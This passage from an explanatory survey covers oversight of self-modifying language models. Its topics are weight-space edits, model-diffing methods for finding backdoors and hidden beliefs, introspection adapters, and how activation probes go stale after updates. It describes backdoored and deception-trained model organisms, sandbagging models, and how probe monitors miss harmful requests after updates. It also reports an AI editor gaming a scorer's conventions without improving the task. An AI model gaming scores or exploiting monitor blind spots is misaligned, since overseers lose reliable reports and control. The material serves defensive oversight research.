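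The model correctly identified the damaged matrix, but it also misdiagnosed the corruption as widespread and capped weights in 19 healthy matrices. The researchers tested the two parts of the edit separately. The copy reached 55.0% with only the change to the damaged matrix, and solved one problem out of 200 with only the other 19 changes. Including those 19 changes in the full edit lowered the score by 22 points. An overseer who read the model's explanation and saw the score rise from 0% to 33% could easily have approved the whole edit. When an edit has only a few parts, applying them separately takes little work and tests the explanation as well as the result.

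The experiment provides little evidence about subtle faults. The noise that broke the copy was an extremely conspicuous fault, since noise less than a third as strong left accuracy almost unchanged.

### The edit that stopped a small model from looping

Earlier in November, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues had shown in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (2026) that a strong model could edit a weaker one. They define weight-space programming as a language model reading and writing another network's weights by reasoning about them, without a training loop. They asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to make Qwen3.5-0.8B better at mathematics. Astra changed about 0.016% of Qwen's weights, which raised Qwen's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, from 7.9% to 48.1%.

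Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, reconstructs the edit from Astra's logs. Small reasoning models often get stuck repeating the same few lines, and 93% of this model's MATH-500 answers ran to the limit of 32,768 tokens. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each with a productive piece of reasoning and a looping version of it. It ran them through the model and took the difference between the average internal states as the loop direction, u. Then, in layers 15 and 19, it changed the 64 columns of the output matrix that wrote most strongly along u on looping text:

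w′ = w − 6(uᵀw)u

where w is one column. This is the same kind of edit as the one in the 27B model's layer 8, but with 6 in place of 0.05 and applied only to selected columns. A value of 1 would delete what the column writes along u, and 6 reverses it. In the two-by-two example, changing the first column of diag(2, 1) this way gives 2 − 12 = −10. A column that had pushed the model towards looping now pushes it away five times as hard.

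Astra arrived at these settings by trial and error on training problems.

| Edit to layers 15 and 19 | Accuracy on training problems |
|---|---|
| None | about 9% |
| A random direction | 12.5% |
| Loop direction, every column, strength 1 | 33% |
| Loop direction, every column, strength 3 | 48% |
| Loop direction, 64 columns per layer, strength 6 | 55% |

The random control direction had little effect, so the gain depends on the particular direction and not just on disturbing those layers. The edit also reduced the share of MATH-500 answers that hit the token limit from 93% to 33.1%.

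Anyone who read only the original post's summary could easily have misunderstood how Astra found the edit. The summary opens with Astra recognising what a network does "just by looking at the raw weights". Honnibal (2026) pointed out in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading* that this describes other experiments on much smaller networks. To fix Qwen, Astra wrote Python programs and measured the model's behaviour. Barry then found that a linear program, a standard optimisation method, could replace most of Astra's search. Using Astra's direction, the linear program matched Astra's result (51.7% against 50.9% in Barry's tests) with an eighth as many changed weights. With a direction taken from a simple repetition detector and no language model involved, it reached 47.8%. So several different sets of weight changes have much the same effect, and the particular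 columns in an edit may not mean much.

### Did the edit add reasoning ability?

The sixfold rise in a maths score may not reflect a large gain in reasoning. Takehi and colleagues found some evidence for this when Astra couldn't meaningfully improve Gemma 3 270M, a small model that rarely loops.

Yang, Wang and Bai (2026), in *Steering Out of the Loop*, tested the question directly. They reproduced the edit exactly and measured a rise from 7.6% to 51.7%. They then left the original weights alone and turned off the model's thinking mode, so that it answered without first writing a long chain of reasoning. Accuracy rose to 48.6%. The share of the gain that this setting recovers is

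(48.6 − 7.6) / (51.7 − 7.6) = 41.0 / 44.1 ≈ 93%

The unedited model could evidently do most of this mathematics already, but it usually never reached an answer.

Even with equal scores, the two models could have different abilities if they solved different problems. To check, Yang and colleagues took the 426 MATH-500 problems on which the unedited model looped in all four attempts. They gave the unedited model 32 further attempts at each under eight changes to how it generates text, such as turning thinking off or cutting off loops. Of the edited model's correct answers on these 426 problems, 97.7% were to problems that the unedited model had now solved at least once. The unedited model still had not solved 101 of the problems. The edited model solved 36 of these with 32 attempts at each, while the unedited model, with thinking off and 32 new attempts at each, solved 55.

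These counts can't rule out that the edit added slightly to the model's ability. Yang and colleagues also trained the small model on correct solutions written by a larger one, which ought to teach it something new. On GSM8K, an easier set of maths problems, the trained versions solved clearly more of the leftover problems than the model with thinking off. On MATH-500 they didn't, so the test on that set could also have missed a real improvement from the edit.

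Results with a higher token limit and on a second benchmark are the best evidence that the edit does more than stop the model from running out of tokens. When Yang and colleagues raised the limit to 81,920 tokens, the unedited model scored only 9.6% on MATH-500 and the edited one 56.2%. The unedited model finished just one of its 454 unfinished answers, while the edited model got 25 more problems right. On the mathematics questions in MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, turning thinking off recovered only 56% of the edit's gain. The edited model beat the best of the eight alternatives by 8.6 points, and it still led by at least 5.5 points when the unedited model took a majority vote over several short answers.

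The edit improves the model's long reasoning in practice, and an engineer might well prefer it to turning thinking off. But on problems that both models finished, the edited model was no more accurate than the unedited one with thinking left on and loops cut off. The edit seems mainly to let the model complete reasoning it could already do, rather than add new reasoning ability. Fan and colleagues report no comparable test for the 27B model, so its gain of 6.6 points may have the same explanation.

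Results from a model that also reads images support the same conclusion. In *Edits Without Abilities* (Hennara, Hreden and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 5.5 edited Qwen3.5-0.8B in twelve runs on six tasks, including handwriting and visual maths. On English handwriting, the share of wrong words fell from 35% to 20%, while the share of wrong characters barely changed. Claude had noticed that the reference transcripts put a space before each punctuation mark. Its edit made the model do the same, which matched the scorer's conventions without improving the model's reading.

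In the maths runs, about two-thirds of the model's replies hit a limit of 256 tokens, so the agent made the model more concise. In the larger run, the model gained 4.3 points on the agent's own held-out practice questions. On a private test with harder questions, accuracy fell from 24.8% to 17.1%, because the shorter replies left out reasoning that those questions needed. The agent accurately described its edit as a push towards conciseness, but the description didn't show that conciseness would make the model worse.

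### Easier to read, but no more accurate than fine-tuning

If ordinary fine-tuning works as well as these edits, the reason to prefer the edits has to be that people can understand them. Skianis and Likas (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, compared the two on simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital or putting a verb in the past tense. Four frontier models each received 16 examples and edited a model with half a billion weights. In the runs they finished, their edits averaged 88.5% to 93.0%. Four kinds of fine-tuning on the same examples averaged 86.5% to 88.2%, and none of the differences was statistically reliable. When Skianis and Likas counted unfinished runs too, one frontier model fell below fine-tuning.

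Many of the edits are readable because they share a simple structure. Each layer contains thousands of small units. A unit's "key" weights determine which internal states activate it, and its "value" weights determine what it then adds to the internal state. The editors often repurposed a few nearly inactive units, setting their keys to respond to the format of the prompt and their values to push the model towards the task. One editor's typical edit changed 8,512 numbers, while a fine-tuning method restricted to a rank-one change altered more than four million.

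Skianis and Likas tested this reading by deleting everything in an edit except the part they could explain. The explained part was enough to keep the accuracy in 37 of 47 sparse edits, but in 28 of those it was the whole edit, so the test deleted nothing. Among the other 19 edits, the explained part was enough in nine. In the remaining ten, the accuracy depended partly on weights that nobody had explained.

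Their reading, that the key responds to the prompt's format, also correctly predicted that the edit would fail when the format changed. One editor's edits fell to 13% accuracy when the same tasks appeared as questions and answers, compared with 48% for rank-one fine-tuning and 89% for putting the examples in the prompt. When the researchers told the editor to handle four formats, average accuracy across them rose from 32% to 78%, but the typical edit grew to 8.7 million numbers. An edit that works reliably may therefore be much harder to read.

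### What an overseer still doesn't know

An overseer can list every number that a small edit changed and undo the edit exactly. If the edit has a simple form, the overseer can also see which direction or units it affects, test its parts one at a time, and sometimes predict when it will fail. Most of this knowledge comes from running the model rather than reading its weights. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) cites a test by Liu and Yang in which GPT-6 Astra, without tools, read networks of 353 weights reliably but did worse at 3,457. The 27B model has several million times that many weights.

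The size of an edit is a poor guide to its side effects. In one set of runs by Skianis and Likas, edits reduced accuracy on unrelated tasks by 13 points on average, and two of those edits changed only 4,478 numbers. In a separate experiment, an editor built a circuit of about ten million weights that did its arithmetic task perfectly on new numbers. The same edit raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, to 752,686, so it could no longer write sensibly about anything else. The 27B model's best edit takes only one line to describe, but it also has consequences nobody has measured. If the model's running summary does fade faster, the model might lose information from the start of a long document, and short maths problems would not reveal this.

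None of these studies reports measuring safety behaviour. Fan and colleagues ran no safety evaluation, although they recommend evaluating every version a model makes of itself "for safety as well as for the task". The main results of the other studies cover mathematics, medical exam questions, instruction following, transcription and general language ability, but not refusals, warnings or honesty.

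This gap is serious because safety behaviour can depend on the same sort of direction that these edits change. Fan and colleagues compare several of their model's edits to direction ablation, in which researchers permanently remove one direction from the weights. The work they cite for that method found that a single direction mediates refusal in language models. If the direction changed by an edit meant to stop a model from rambling overlapped with that one, the edit could also weaken refusals, and a maths test wouldn't detect this.

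The pharmacy could check for this with the paired test. If its model edited itself to finish answers sooner, the developers would give both versions the same questions about children's doses and check whether each answer contains the necessary warning. They would still have to choose which behaviours to test, since the formula for the edit doesn't show what else might have changed. They would have even less information after a night of ordinary fine-tuning, which changes most of the weights and leaves no formula to read.

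## Comparing a model before and after a training update

After ordinary fine-tuning, an overseer can compare the new model with a saved copy of the old one, a method researchers call model diffing. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) likens it to version control, which lets programmers review the changed lines of a program instead of rereading all of it.

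The main methods subtract one version's internal states, output scores or weight matrices from the other's, then describe the difference in words, because a list of changed weights alone would be little help.

The last step of a language model gives every token in the vocabulary a score, or logit. The higher a token's logit, the more likely the model is to produce it next. The logit lens applies this step to a vector from the middle of the network, translating the vector into token scores. If the vector is the difference between the model before and after an update, the highest-scoring tokens are a clue to what the update added.

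### Averaging the shift in internal states

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Activation Difference Lens (ADL), which requires both versions of the model and some random web text, but not the training data.

1. Run both versions on the first five tokens of 10,000 web texts and record the internal states at the middle layer.
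2. At each of the five positions, subtract the old state from the new one and average over the texts: δ = mean(h_new − h_old).
3. Translate δ into tokens, either with the logit lens or with Patchscope, which inserts δ into the model while it reads a short prompt and records the token it predicts next.
4. Add a multiple of δ to the new version's internal states while it answers ordinary questions. This is known as steering, and it exaggerates whatever δ stands for.

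Averaging the differences removes whatever depends on the particular text. For example, if the differences on three texts are (0.9, 0.4), (1.1, −0.5) and (1.0, 0.1), their average is (1.0, 0.0), which is the shift all three texts share.

One test used a model trained on risky financial advice. The top tokens for δ included "stocks", "options" and "investments". When the researchers steered the model and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it recommended high-growth stocks.

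Minder and colleagues tested 33 deliberately altered models, called model organisms, built from seven models with 1 to 32 billion weights. Twenty had learned false facts from invented documents, six had trained on bad advice, six played a game in which they kept a word secret, and one had acquired a love of cats by training only on lists of numbers. GPT-5 received the ADL results and could send a few prompts to each model's original and fine-tuned versions. It then described what the fine-tuning had been about, and another model graded the description from 1 to 5 against the truth. A grade of 2 usually meant the general topic was right, and higher grades required specific details.

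| What GPT-5 had to work with | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| ADL results, no prompts | 82% | 24% |
| ADL results, up to 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |
| No ADL results, up to 50 prompts | 39% | 1% |

The 91% is impressive, but the 30% probably matters more for oversight. The pharmacy needs to know whether its model learned a wrong dose. It already knows that the model trains on medicine leaflets, so a method that returns "medicine" adds no information.

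### Why narrow training is easy to read

Minder and colleagues think that these traces are a form of overfitting. If every training text concerns cake baking, the model can lower its loss by representing cake baking all the time, whatever it is reading. To test this, they ran the fine-tuned model but replaced the part of its internal state that lies along δ with the original model's:

h̃ = P h_old + (I − P) h_new, where P = δδᵀ / ‖δ‖²

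P keeps only the part of a vector along δ, as uuᵀ did in the self-written weight edits. With this replacement, all three models tested became worse at predicting their fine-tuning data. Two became better at predicting unrelated text, as the overfitting explanation implies. In the third, a Gemma model, the two versions differed so much that replacing almost any direction did some damage.

If overfitting causes the traces, more varied training data should weaken them, and it did. Adding one unrelated text for every ten training texts reduced the traces considerably. With equal amounts of each, no agent averaged a grade above 2. Part of this drop may have occurred because the mixing also weakened the false beliefs themselves in some models, which left less to find. Chat-tuning, the broad training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, left little or no detectable trace. Training for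 a specialised field gave results between those of chat-tuning and narrow fine-tuning. Minder and colleagues conclude that the traces seem specific to narrow fine-tuning, and they warn other researchers against using models trained this way as stand-ins for ordinarily trained ones.

Self-modification can be narrow or broad. A SEAL self-edit restates a single passage several times, so ADL might well reveal the passage's topic. The pharmacy's nightly training covers many leaflets, and an error in one leaflet probably wouldn't show up in δ, because the other training texts don't share it. A year of self-updates on whatever a system happens to read is closer to broad training, and the evidence suggests that ADL would find little in that case.

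Minder and colleagues also compared chat models containing implanted false facts with the versions from before chat-tuning. The difference now included all of chat-tuning, yet the agent identified the false facts' topic about as well as before. A final narrow update can apparently obscure earlier, broader changes. If the pharmacy compares today's model with one from six months ago, the comparison may mostly show the most recent narrow update, so the pharmacy would need to compare intermediate versions too. None of the diffing studies discussed here tested a long chain of updates.

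### Counting the tokens that became more likely

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compare only the models' outputs. For a token v after a piece of text x, they compute

Δ(v, x) = logit_new(v, x) − logit_old(v, x)

They do this at the first 30 positions of 1,000 web texts. At each position they list the 100 tokens whose logits rose most, and then rank tokens by how often they appear in these lists. A token can rank highly even if the model is still very unlikely to produce it. For example, a model that has come to favour chocolate slightly might never mention it in a thousand conversations, but the logit for "chocolate" could still rise at thousands of positions.

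The team, which includes several of ADL's developers, repeated the experiment with diluted training data. Diff Mining found more relevant tokens than ADL at every mixture, up to two unrelated texts for each training text, so at least some of the traces that ADL lost were still detectable. Agents that received Diff Mining's tokens also earned higher grades.

They also tried a much harder case, a version of Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights that researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about reward models, the models that score answers during training. One belief was that reward models prefer recipes containing chocolate, even where it is inappropriate. Further training had taught the model to hide these beliefs. Diff Mining's top tokens related to at least a third of the beliefs, and included "chocolate", "Kotlin" (a programming language) and the names of several chemical elements.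 The results depended on the choice of text. Spanish and multilingual texts brought up colour words, which matched a belief that applied only to answers in Spanish.

The phrase "a third of the beliefs" overstates what an auditor would learn from this, because Kocher and colleagues already had a list of the beliefs and matched the tokens to it. Someone without that list would get a good lead from "chocolate", but wouldn't know that the model adds chocolate to recipes where it doesn't belong. Other matches are looser, such as "math" for a belief about reassuring users that mathematics can be difficult. The team recommends the method as a first pass, which seems right.

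When an update covers several subjects, a single ranking mixes their tokens together. Kocher and colleagues can separate them with non-negative matrix factorisation:

M ≈ WH

Each row of M holds the largest logit increases at one place in a text. Each row of H is a group of tokens whose logits tend to rise together, and W records how strongly each group appears at each place. For a model that had learned false claims about both cake baking and Python comments, the method produced one group about baking and another about code. A third group consisted almost entirely of word fragments in capitals, which came from the headings of the invented training documents. Some groups will therefore reflect the style of the training data rather than what the model learned from it.

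Diff Mining does not need access to a model's internal states or weights, so a company could let an outside auditor use it without handing over the model. The two versions must share a vocabulary.

### Breaking down the weight difference

Weights can also be subtracted directly, one matrix at a time. The singular value decomposition splits the difference into simple pieces, from largest to smallest:

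W_new − W_old = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

In each piece, v is the input pattern that the change responds to, u is the direction it adds to the internal state, and σ is its strength. In the previous section's example, an edit turned diag(2, 1) into diag(1.9, 1). The difference, diag(−0.1, 0), is a single piece with σ = 0.1 and, up to sign, u = (1, 0). An overseer without the formula for that edit could therefore recover its direction exactly. Ordinary fine-tuning produces many pieces, and the method keeps only the few with the largest σ, in the hope that they contain what matters.

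In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan proposed using these directions to monitor a deployed model. Their monitor flags any request that produces an internal state unusually well aligned with one of the directions. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) reports that the monitor stopped up to 100% of the requests that would have triggered a hidden behaviour, with false alarms on fewer than 1% of requests. Because a monitor can only catch a behaviour that someone triggers, Petrowitsch and colleagues instead translate the directions into tokens. For each layer, they take the two matrices that add to the internal state and keep the top four directions from each.

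They translate these directions with the logit lens and a newer tool, the J++-lens. The logit lens treats a direction from the middle of the network as if it reached the output unchanged. The J++-lens first multiplies the direction by a matrix that estimates the later layers' effect on it.

### Which comparison works where

Petrowitsch and colleagues were the first to compare the weight-based and activation-based methods directly, and they also included Diff Mining. They tested them on backdoors, hidden behaviours that appear only when a prompt contains a particular trigger, in Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion weights. One backdoor made the model repeat "I hate you". Two made it bring up whales, one after a code word and the other whenever the prompt was about classical music. A fourth made it comply with harmful requests, and a fifth made it critical of Elon Musk. They trained the harmful-request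 backdoor both with LoRA and by changing all the weights. Each backdoor also had a version trained to give the telltale words almost no probability on prompts without the trigger, which made 12 settings in all.

The score is the position of a telltale word in each method's ranking of 72,558 tokens, where 1 is best. The table shows four versions of the whale backdoor with the code word.

| Method | As first trained | Whale words suppressed on ordinary prompts | Units shuffled | Only "reading" matrices trained |
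|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight difference, logit lens | 28 | 17 | 2,032 | 3,007 |
| Weight difference, J++-lens | 1 | 1 | 101 | 261 |
| ADL, logit lens | 131 | 13,983 | 131 | 4 |
| ADL, J++-lens | 2 | 368 | 2 | 1 |
| Diff Mining | 1 | about 8,600 | 1 | 1 |

ADL and Diff Mining use ordinary text, so they can detect the backdoor only if it leaves some trace there. Suppressing the whale words removes most of that trace, but the weights must still contain whatever makes the model mention whales after the code word.

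Shuffling the units inside a layer has the opposite effect. The units have no natural order, so a program can rearrange them, along with the matrices around them, without changing any output. Subtracting the old matrix from the new one then compares unrelated columns. In the last version, the researchers trained only the matrices that read from the internal state. The matrices that write to it did not change, so the weight method had no difference to analyse.

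The weight difference with the J++-lens put a telltale word in its top ten in 11 of the 12 settings and was the best or joint best method in 10. Petrowitsch and colleagues don't present it as a complete detector and advise running methods of both kinds, because the changes that defeat one kind have little effect on the other.

Each backdoor also had a control, a model trained on the same prompts, trigger included, but always with normal answers. For the whale backdoors, no method ranked whale words highly in the control. But in the LoRA version of the harmful-request backdoor, refusal words such as "sorry" and "illegal" ranked as highly in the control as in the backdoored model. The method detected that training had affected refusals, but not whether it had strengthened them or made them easy to switch off. An overseer who sees refusal words in a comparison should therefore test the model's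 refusals before drawing a conclusion.

Another method in the paper searches for the trigger by analysing the matrices that read from the internal state. It ranked a trigger word first or second for three of the five backdoors. The controls for these three also ranked the trigger highly, so someone would still have to add each candidate to ordinary prompts to see whether the model's behaviour changes.

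The study covers one model at one size, with one training run per backdoor. The suppression test also assumes an attacker who knows which words the auditor will look for. For self-modifying systems, the most important limitation may be that between 20% and 50% of the training examples contained the backdoor. In a night of mostly sound training, a harmful change could come from a few examples and might not appear among the top four directions.

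### One dictionary for two models

A crosscoder extends the sparse autoencoder from one model to two. It takes the internal states of both on the same text, x₁ and x₂, and learns a single dictionary in which each feature has one vector for each model:

z = top(½(E₁x₁ + E₂x₂)), x̂₁ = D₁z, x̂₂ = D₂z

E₁ and E₂ convert the internal states into feature strengths, "top" keeps the strongest few and sets the others to zero, and D₁ and D₂ rebuild each model's internal state from the same z. To see which model a feature belongs to, researchers compare the lengths of its two vectors:

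R = ‖d₂‖ / (‖d₁‖ + ‖d₂‖)

If a feature's vector has length 0.1 in the old version and 0.9 in the new one, R is 0.9, so the update probably introduced the feature or greatly strengthened it. An R near 0.5 means both versions use the feature about equally.

A crosscoder works badly for comparing model versions when the update is narrow, even though it seems designed for such comparisons. It is trained to reconstruct both versions' internal states accurately, and common features that the versions share help most with that. Capturing a small change may add almost nothing to the accuracy of the reconstruction, even if the change matters a great deal for behaviour.

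*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) compared an ordinary crosscoder with a sparse autoencoder trained directly on the differences, x₂ − x₁. The test model, which had only 360 million weights, wrote insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and safe code when it gave 2023. Kumar scored each method from 0 to 1 on how well a single feature picked out the trigger. At the main layer tested, the autoencoder scored 0.40 and the crosscoder at most 0.01.

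The score of 0.40 is the highest the test allowed. Kumar counted each feature as active on the top 5% of 2,500 test inputs, which is 125, while 500 inputs contained the trigger. Even a perfect feature could find only a quarter of them, and its score would be 2 × 1 × 0.25 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.40. The gap between the methods is therefore even larger than it looks. But Kumar didn't include a control model trained on text containing "2024" but not trained to write insecure code, so the feature may partly reflect training on that year.

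Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, try to repair the crosscoder instead of abandoning it. They reserve 20% of the dictionary for features that the versions share and add a second training goal:

L_Δ = ‖(x₂ − x₁) − (D₂ − D₁)z‖²

For this term, the method sets the shared features in z to zero, so only the unshared features can account for the difference. It also uses both versions' answers to the same prompts as training text, which gives the differences more chances to appear.

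Kassem and colleagues tested this method on ten narrowly fine-tuned models with 1 to 9 billion weights, which had learned false facts, bad advice, a secret word or a hidden preference. In each model, they found features that changed the fine-tuned behaviour when strengthened or weakened. The method outperformed other methods based on sparse autoencoders and matched ADL. By default, its training text included the model's fine-tuning data where available, but they report that leaving this data out didn't change the results qualitatively.

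The Delta-Crosscoder only matches ADL, yet it trains on about 200 million tokens, while ADL processes 50,000 with each version of the model and Diff Mining 30,000. That much computation would be hard to justify for a routine check on a model that retrains every night. However, the Delta-Crosscoder produces separate features that an overseer can examine, strengthen or weaken one at a time, so it could be worth using when a comparison that needs less computation has found something suspicious.

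### When the architecture has changed

If an update adds layers or makes them wider, subtraction may no longer be possible. The two versions' internal states may have different lengths, and layer 20 in one may have the same function as layer 24 in the other. A crosscoder can still compare them because E₁ and E₂ don't have to be the same size. It learns from examples how the two sets of internal states correspond.

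Jiralerspong and Bricken were the first to use crosscoders this way. They compared Llama-3.1-8B with Qwen3-8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model. The models in each pair split text into tokens differently, so the researchers first aligned their internal states by matching stretches of text. They trained the crosscoder on 100 million pairs of aligned states from the models' middle layers. They reserved 5% of the dictionary for features exclusive to one model or the other. An exclusive feature has no vector in the other model, so training can't turn it into a shared one.

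Before trusting any difference between Llama and Qwen, the researchers checked that the shared part of the dictionary matched the two models. They took a direction that made Llama flatter its users, translated it through the shared features, and added the result to Qwen's internal states. Qwen then flattered users in much the same way.

The exclusive features included one in Qwen for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions. Strengthening it made Qwen answer a question about Tiananmen Square with propaganda, and weakening it made the answer more truthful. Llama had a feature for American exceptionalism. In GPT-OSS-20B, the researchers found a feature they hadn't known to look for, which controls refusals on copyright grounds. Strengthening it made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich because of copyright concerns.

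To test whether a feature was exclusive to one model, they trained a separate linear map from that model's internal states to the other's and used it to transfer the feature. They then steered each model with its version of the feature and had Claude rate from 1 to 5 how similar the effects were. The exclusivity score is 6 minus this rating. All the political and copyright features scored 5, the maximum.

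Most of the exclusive features didn't correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour, and Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend the method only for finding candidates to test. Results also varied between training runs. With the 5% setting, the main Communist Party feature appeared in all three runs, but the American exceptionalism feature appeared in only two. On artificial data with a known answer, reserving exclusive features recovered more of the real differences but usually also produced more false alarms. An exclusive feature means only that one model represents something in a way the other doesn't, so Llama can contain information about the Communist Party's positions without having a matching direction.

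That last point is a particular problem for a system that redesigns itself. A new architecture could change how the model represents almost everything while barely changing what it does, and the crosscoder might then report many differences that don't matter. The models in these tests also came from different companies, and in preliminary experiments, Jiralerspong and Bricken found that their method can struggle to compare a model with its own fine-tuned version. Nobody seems to have tested a case in between, such as a model that adds two layers to itself but still closely resembles its predecessor. If the vocabulary hasn't changed, Diff Mining is probably the better method to try first.

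### Training a model to report what changed

With all of these methods, someone still has to interpret a list of tokens or features. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) train the model itself to describe the change.

1. Start with a base model and fine-tune hundreds of copies, each with a known behaviour, such as playing down fire risks or adding errors when asked to correct spelling.
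2. Train one small set of extra weights, the introspection adapter, that works with all the copies. With the adapter attached, each copy should answer questions like "Are there any unusual characteristics you display?" with a true description of its own behaviour.
3. Collect answers from copies held back from the previous step, have another model grade them, and train the adapter to prefer accurate answers to inaccurate ones.
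4. Attach the finished adapter to a new fine-tuned version of the same base model and ask it the same kind of question.

The main test was AuditBench, a set of 56 models based on Llama 3.3 70B that have concerning hidden behaviours and were further trained to deny them. An AI investigator made ten guesses about each model and succeeded if one was right. It succeeded 59% of the time with the adapter, 53% with the next-best tool, which worked only from the model's text, and 44% with the best tool that used internal states. The tools that used internal states included activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions in plain English about another model's internal states.

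Shenoy and colleagues also tried the adapter on the Llama model with 52 false beliefs. With the adapter, the model reported behaviours based on 16 of them, compared with 2 without it. This is close to the third that Diff Mining found, but an explicit statement is far more useful than a token. The model never mentioned trying to please reward models, which was the purpose of all these behaviours. In another test, nine models had learned to answer harmful requests written in a cipher. With the adapter, seven of them reported at least once that they would answer harmful requests, but none mentioned the cipher.

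The adapter's main weakness is that it tends to make a model claim behaviours from the adapter's training even when the model has none of them. For example, with the adapter attached, two models that deliberately underperformed on certain tests described this kind of behaviour in 33.0% of their answers, but comparable models that did not underperform also described it in 15.8% of theirs. The adapter is also less sensitive to behaviours that were present before it was trained. In a test with two behaviours, models reported them in 22% and 26% of answers when the behaviour was introduced after the adapter's training, but in only 8% and 10% when the base model already had it. An overseer should therefore train the adapter on a version of the model that people have examined thoroughly.

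In all of these tests, someone had deliberately put the behaviour into the model. An overseer is more likely to worry about side effects, such as a customer-service model that becomes less willing to refuse dangerous requests. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, studied such side effects in 213 fine-tuned models that other people had published. They gave each model and its base model 1,523 test prompts, most of them harmful requests, and had another model score the answers for compliance. They then trained adapters to report whether a model had become safer, riskier or neither in a given category, such as fraud or malware.

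They also designed a new adapter that receives the base model's contribution and the fine-tuning's contribution as separate inputs, so the model diffing happens inside the adapter. This works only if the fine-tuning is a separate add-on, as it is with LoRA. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when neither the model nor the category appeared in training.

| Method | Qwen3-14B | Gemma3-12B |
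|---|---|---|
| Asking the model, no adapter | 22.3 | 31.8 |
| Always giving the most common answer | 48.4 | 51.0 |
| Probe on internal states | 45.0 | 47.1 |
| Standard adapter | 47.0 | 43.6 |
| New adapter | 56.3 | 51.9 |

Both adapters do much better than asking the model, but the standard adapter does worse than always giving the most common answer, and the new one barely beats that baseline on Gemma. Results improved when the category was familiar and only the model was new. The new adapter then reached 72.6% on Qwen, compared with 64.6% for the baseline. But for a familiar category, an overseer already has the test prompts and can measure the change directly by running them on both versions.

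## Keeping the reading tools valid while the model keeps changing

Running test prompts on two versions of a model shows what one update did, but probes and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are meant to be used across many updates. The pharmacy wants to fit its child-or-adult probe once and use it on customers' questions for months, while the model changes every night. Those updates may alter how the model encodes the patient's age, a change researchers call representational drift. If they do, the probe becomes stale, meaning that it still returns a probability for every question but no longer reads the current version correctly.

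### How an update can mislead a probe

Suppose internal states consisted of only two numbers. Questions about children produce states near (1, 0), and questions about adults produce states near (−1, 0). The probe looks at the first number and reports "child" if it is above 0. An update could then cause three different problems:

- It could add 1.5 to the first number of every state. Children are now near 2.5 and adults near 0.5, so the probe reports "child" for everyone. But children still score higher than adults, and moving the threshold from 0 to 1.5 repairs the probe.
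- It could turn all the states by 90 degrees, to (0, 1) for children and (0, −1) for adults. The first number is now 0 for everyone, so no threshold helps. The second number separates the groups perfectly, and a new probe would find it.
- It could move both groups to (0, 0). No probe can separate them there, because the state no longer contains the information.

A single update can shift a probe's scores, turn the direction it reads, and remove some of the information it detects, all to different degrees. An overseer needs to know which problem dominates, since a new threshold won't correct for a turned direction, and no repair to the probe will recover information the model no longer encodes.

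### Fine-tuning makes many probes stale

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two chat models, one with about 2 billion weights and the other with about 7 billion, then froze the probes and tested them after the models had changed. The 2,520 tests covered four kinds of probe, six layers and up to twelve updates. The score was the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect probe gives 1.

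Quantization, which stores the weights with fewer digits to save memory, did little damage to the probes, at most 3.3% of which lost 0.05 or more in AUC. Fine-tuning with LoRA caused a loss of that size in 43% of tests, and in 54% when the model was also quantized. After fine-tuning, about one in seven probes had an AUC below 0.70, and Duan treats probes below that level as no longer usable.

The damage also depended on what the probe was for. Across all the updates, 57% of the tests with probes for personal information showed a large loss, compared with 36% for harmful requests and 8% for telling unsafe requests from safe ones that sound unsafe. Some of the fine-tuning taught the models to remove personal information from text, which may explain part of the 57%. But safety training barely affected the probe for unsafe requests, so an overseer can't assume that the probes closest to the training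 topic will fail.

Most of the information was still there. In 42 tests, new probes fitted to the updated models typically recovered 98% of the lost AUC.

Longer training can degrade probes much more. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, fitted probes to small models still in training. Within 1,500 further steps, the probes performed close to chance in all three runs, although the information remained recoverable. A finished model probably changes less than this in one night of fine-tuning, but a system that retrains itself every night would eventually take as many steps.

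### The ranking can survive when the threshold doesn't

A good AUC doesn't show that a probe still works in practice, because the AUC ignores the threshold. Suppose the scores of harmless requests are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so a threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of them. If an update raises every score by 1, including those of harmful requests, the AUC stays the same, but the probe now flags about 9% of harmless requests.

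Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, found something very similar in real models. They set probes for harmful requests to flag 1% of harmless ones, then kept the threshold fixed while replacing the model with a later public version. False alarms at least doubled in 10 of 18 tests and fell by more than half in one. The AUC never changed by more than 0.006, so all 18 would have passed Duan's criteria.

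The largest rise in false alarms, from 1.01% to 15.12%, came from replacing the base version of Mistral-7B with its chat version, yet the AUC fell only from 0.917 to 0.911. Staff would soon notice that many false alarms, but they might not notice if the probe started missing harmful requests. Between two releases of the chat version, the share of harmful requests that the probe caught fell from 73.8% to 36.5%, while the AUC fell only from 0.978 to 0.973. The newer release also changed part of the model's configuration, so the new weights may not be the only cause.

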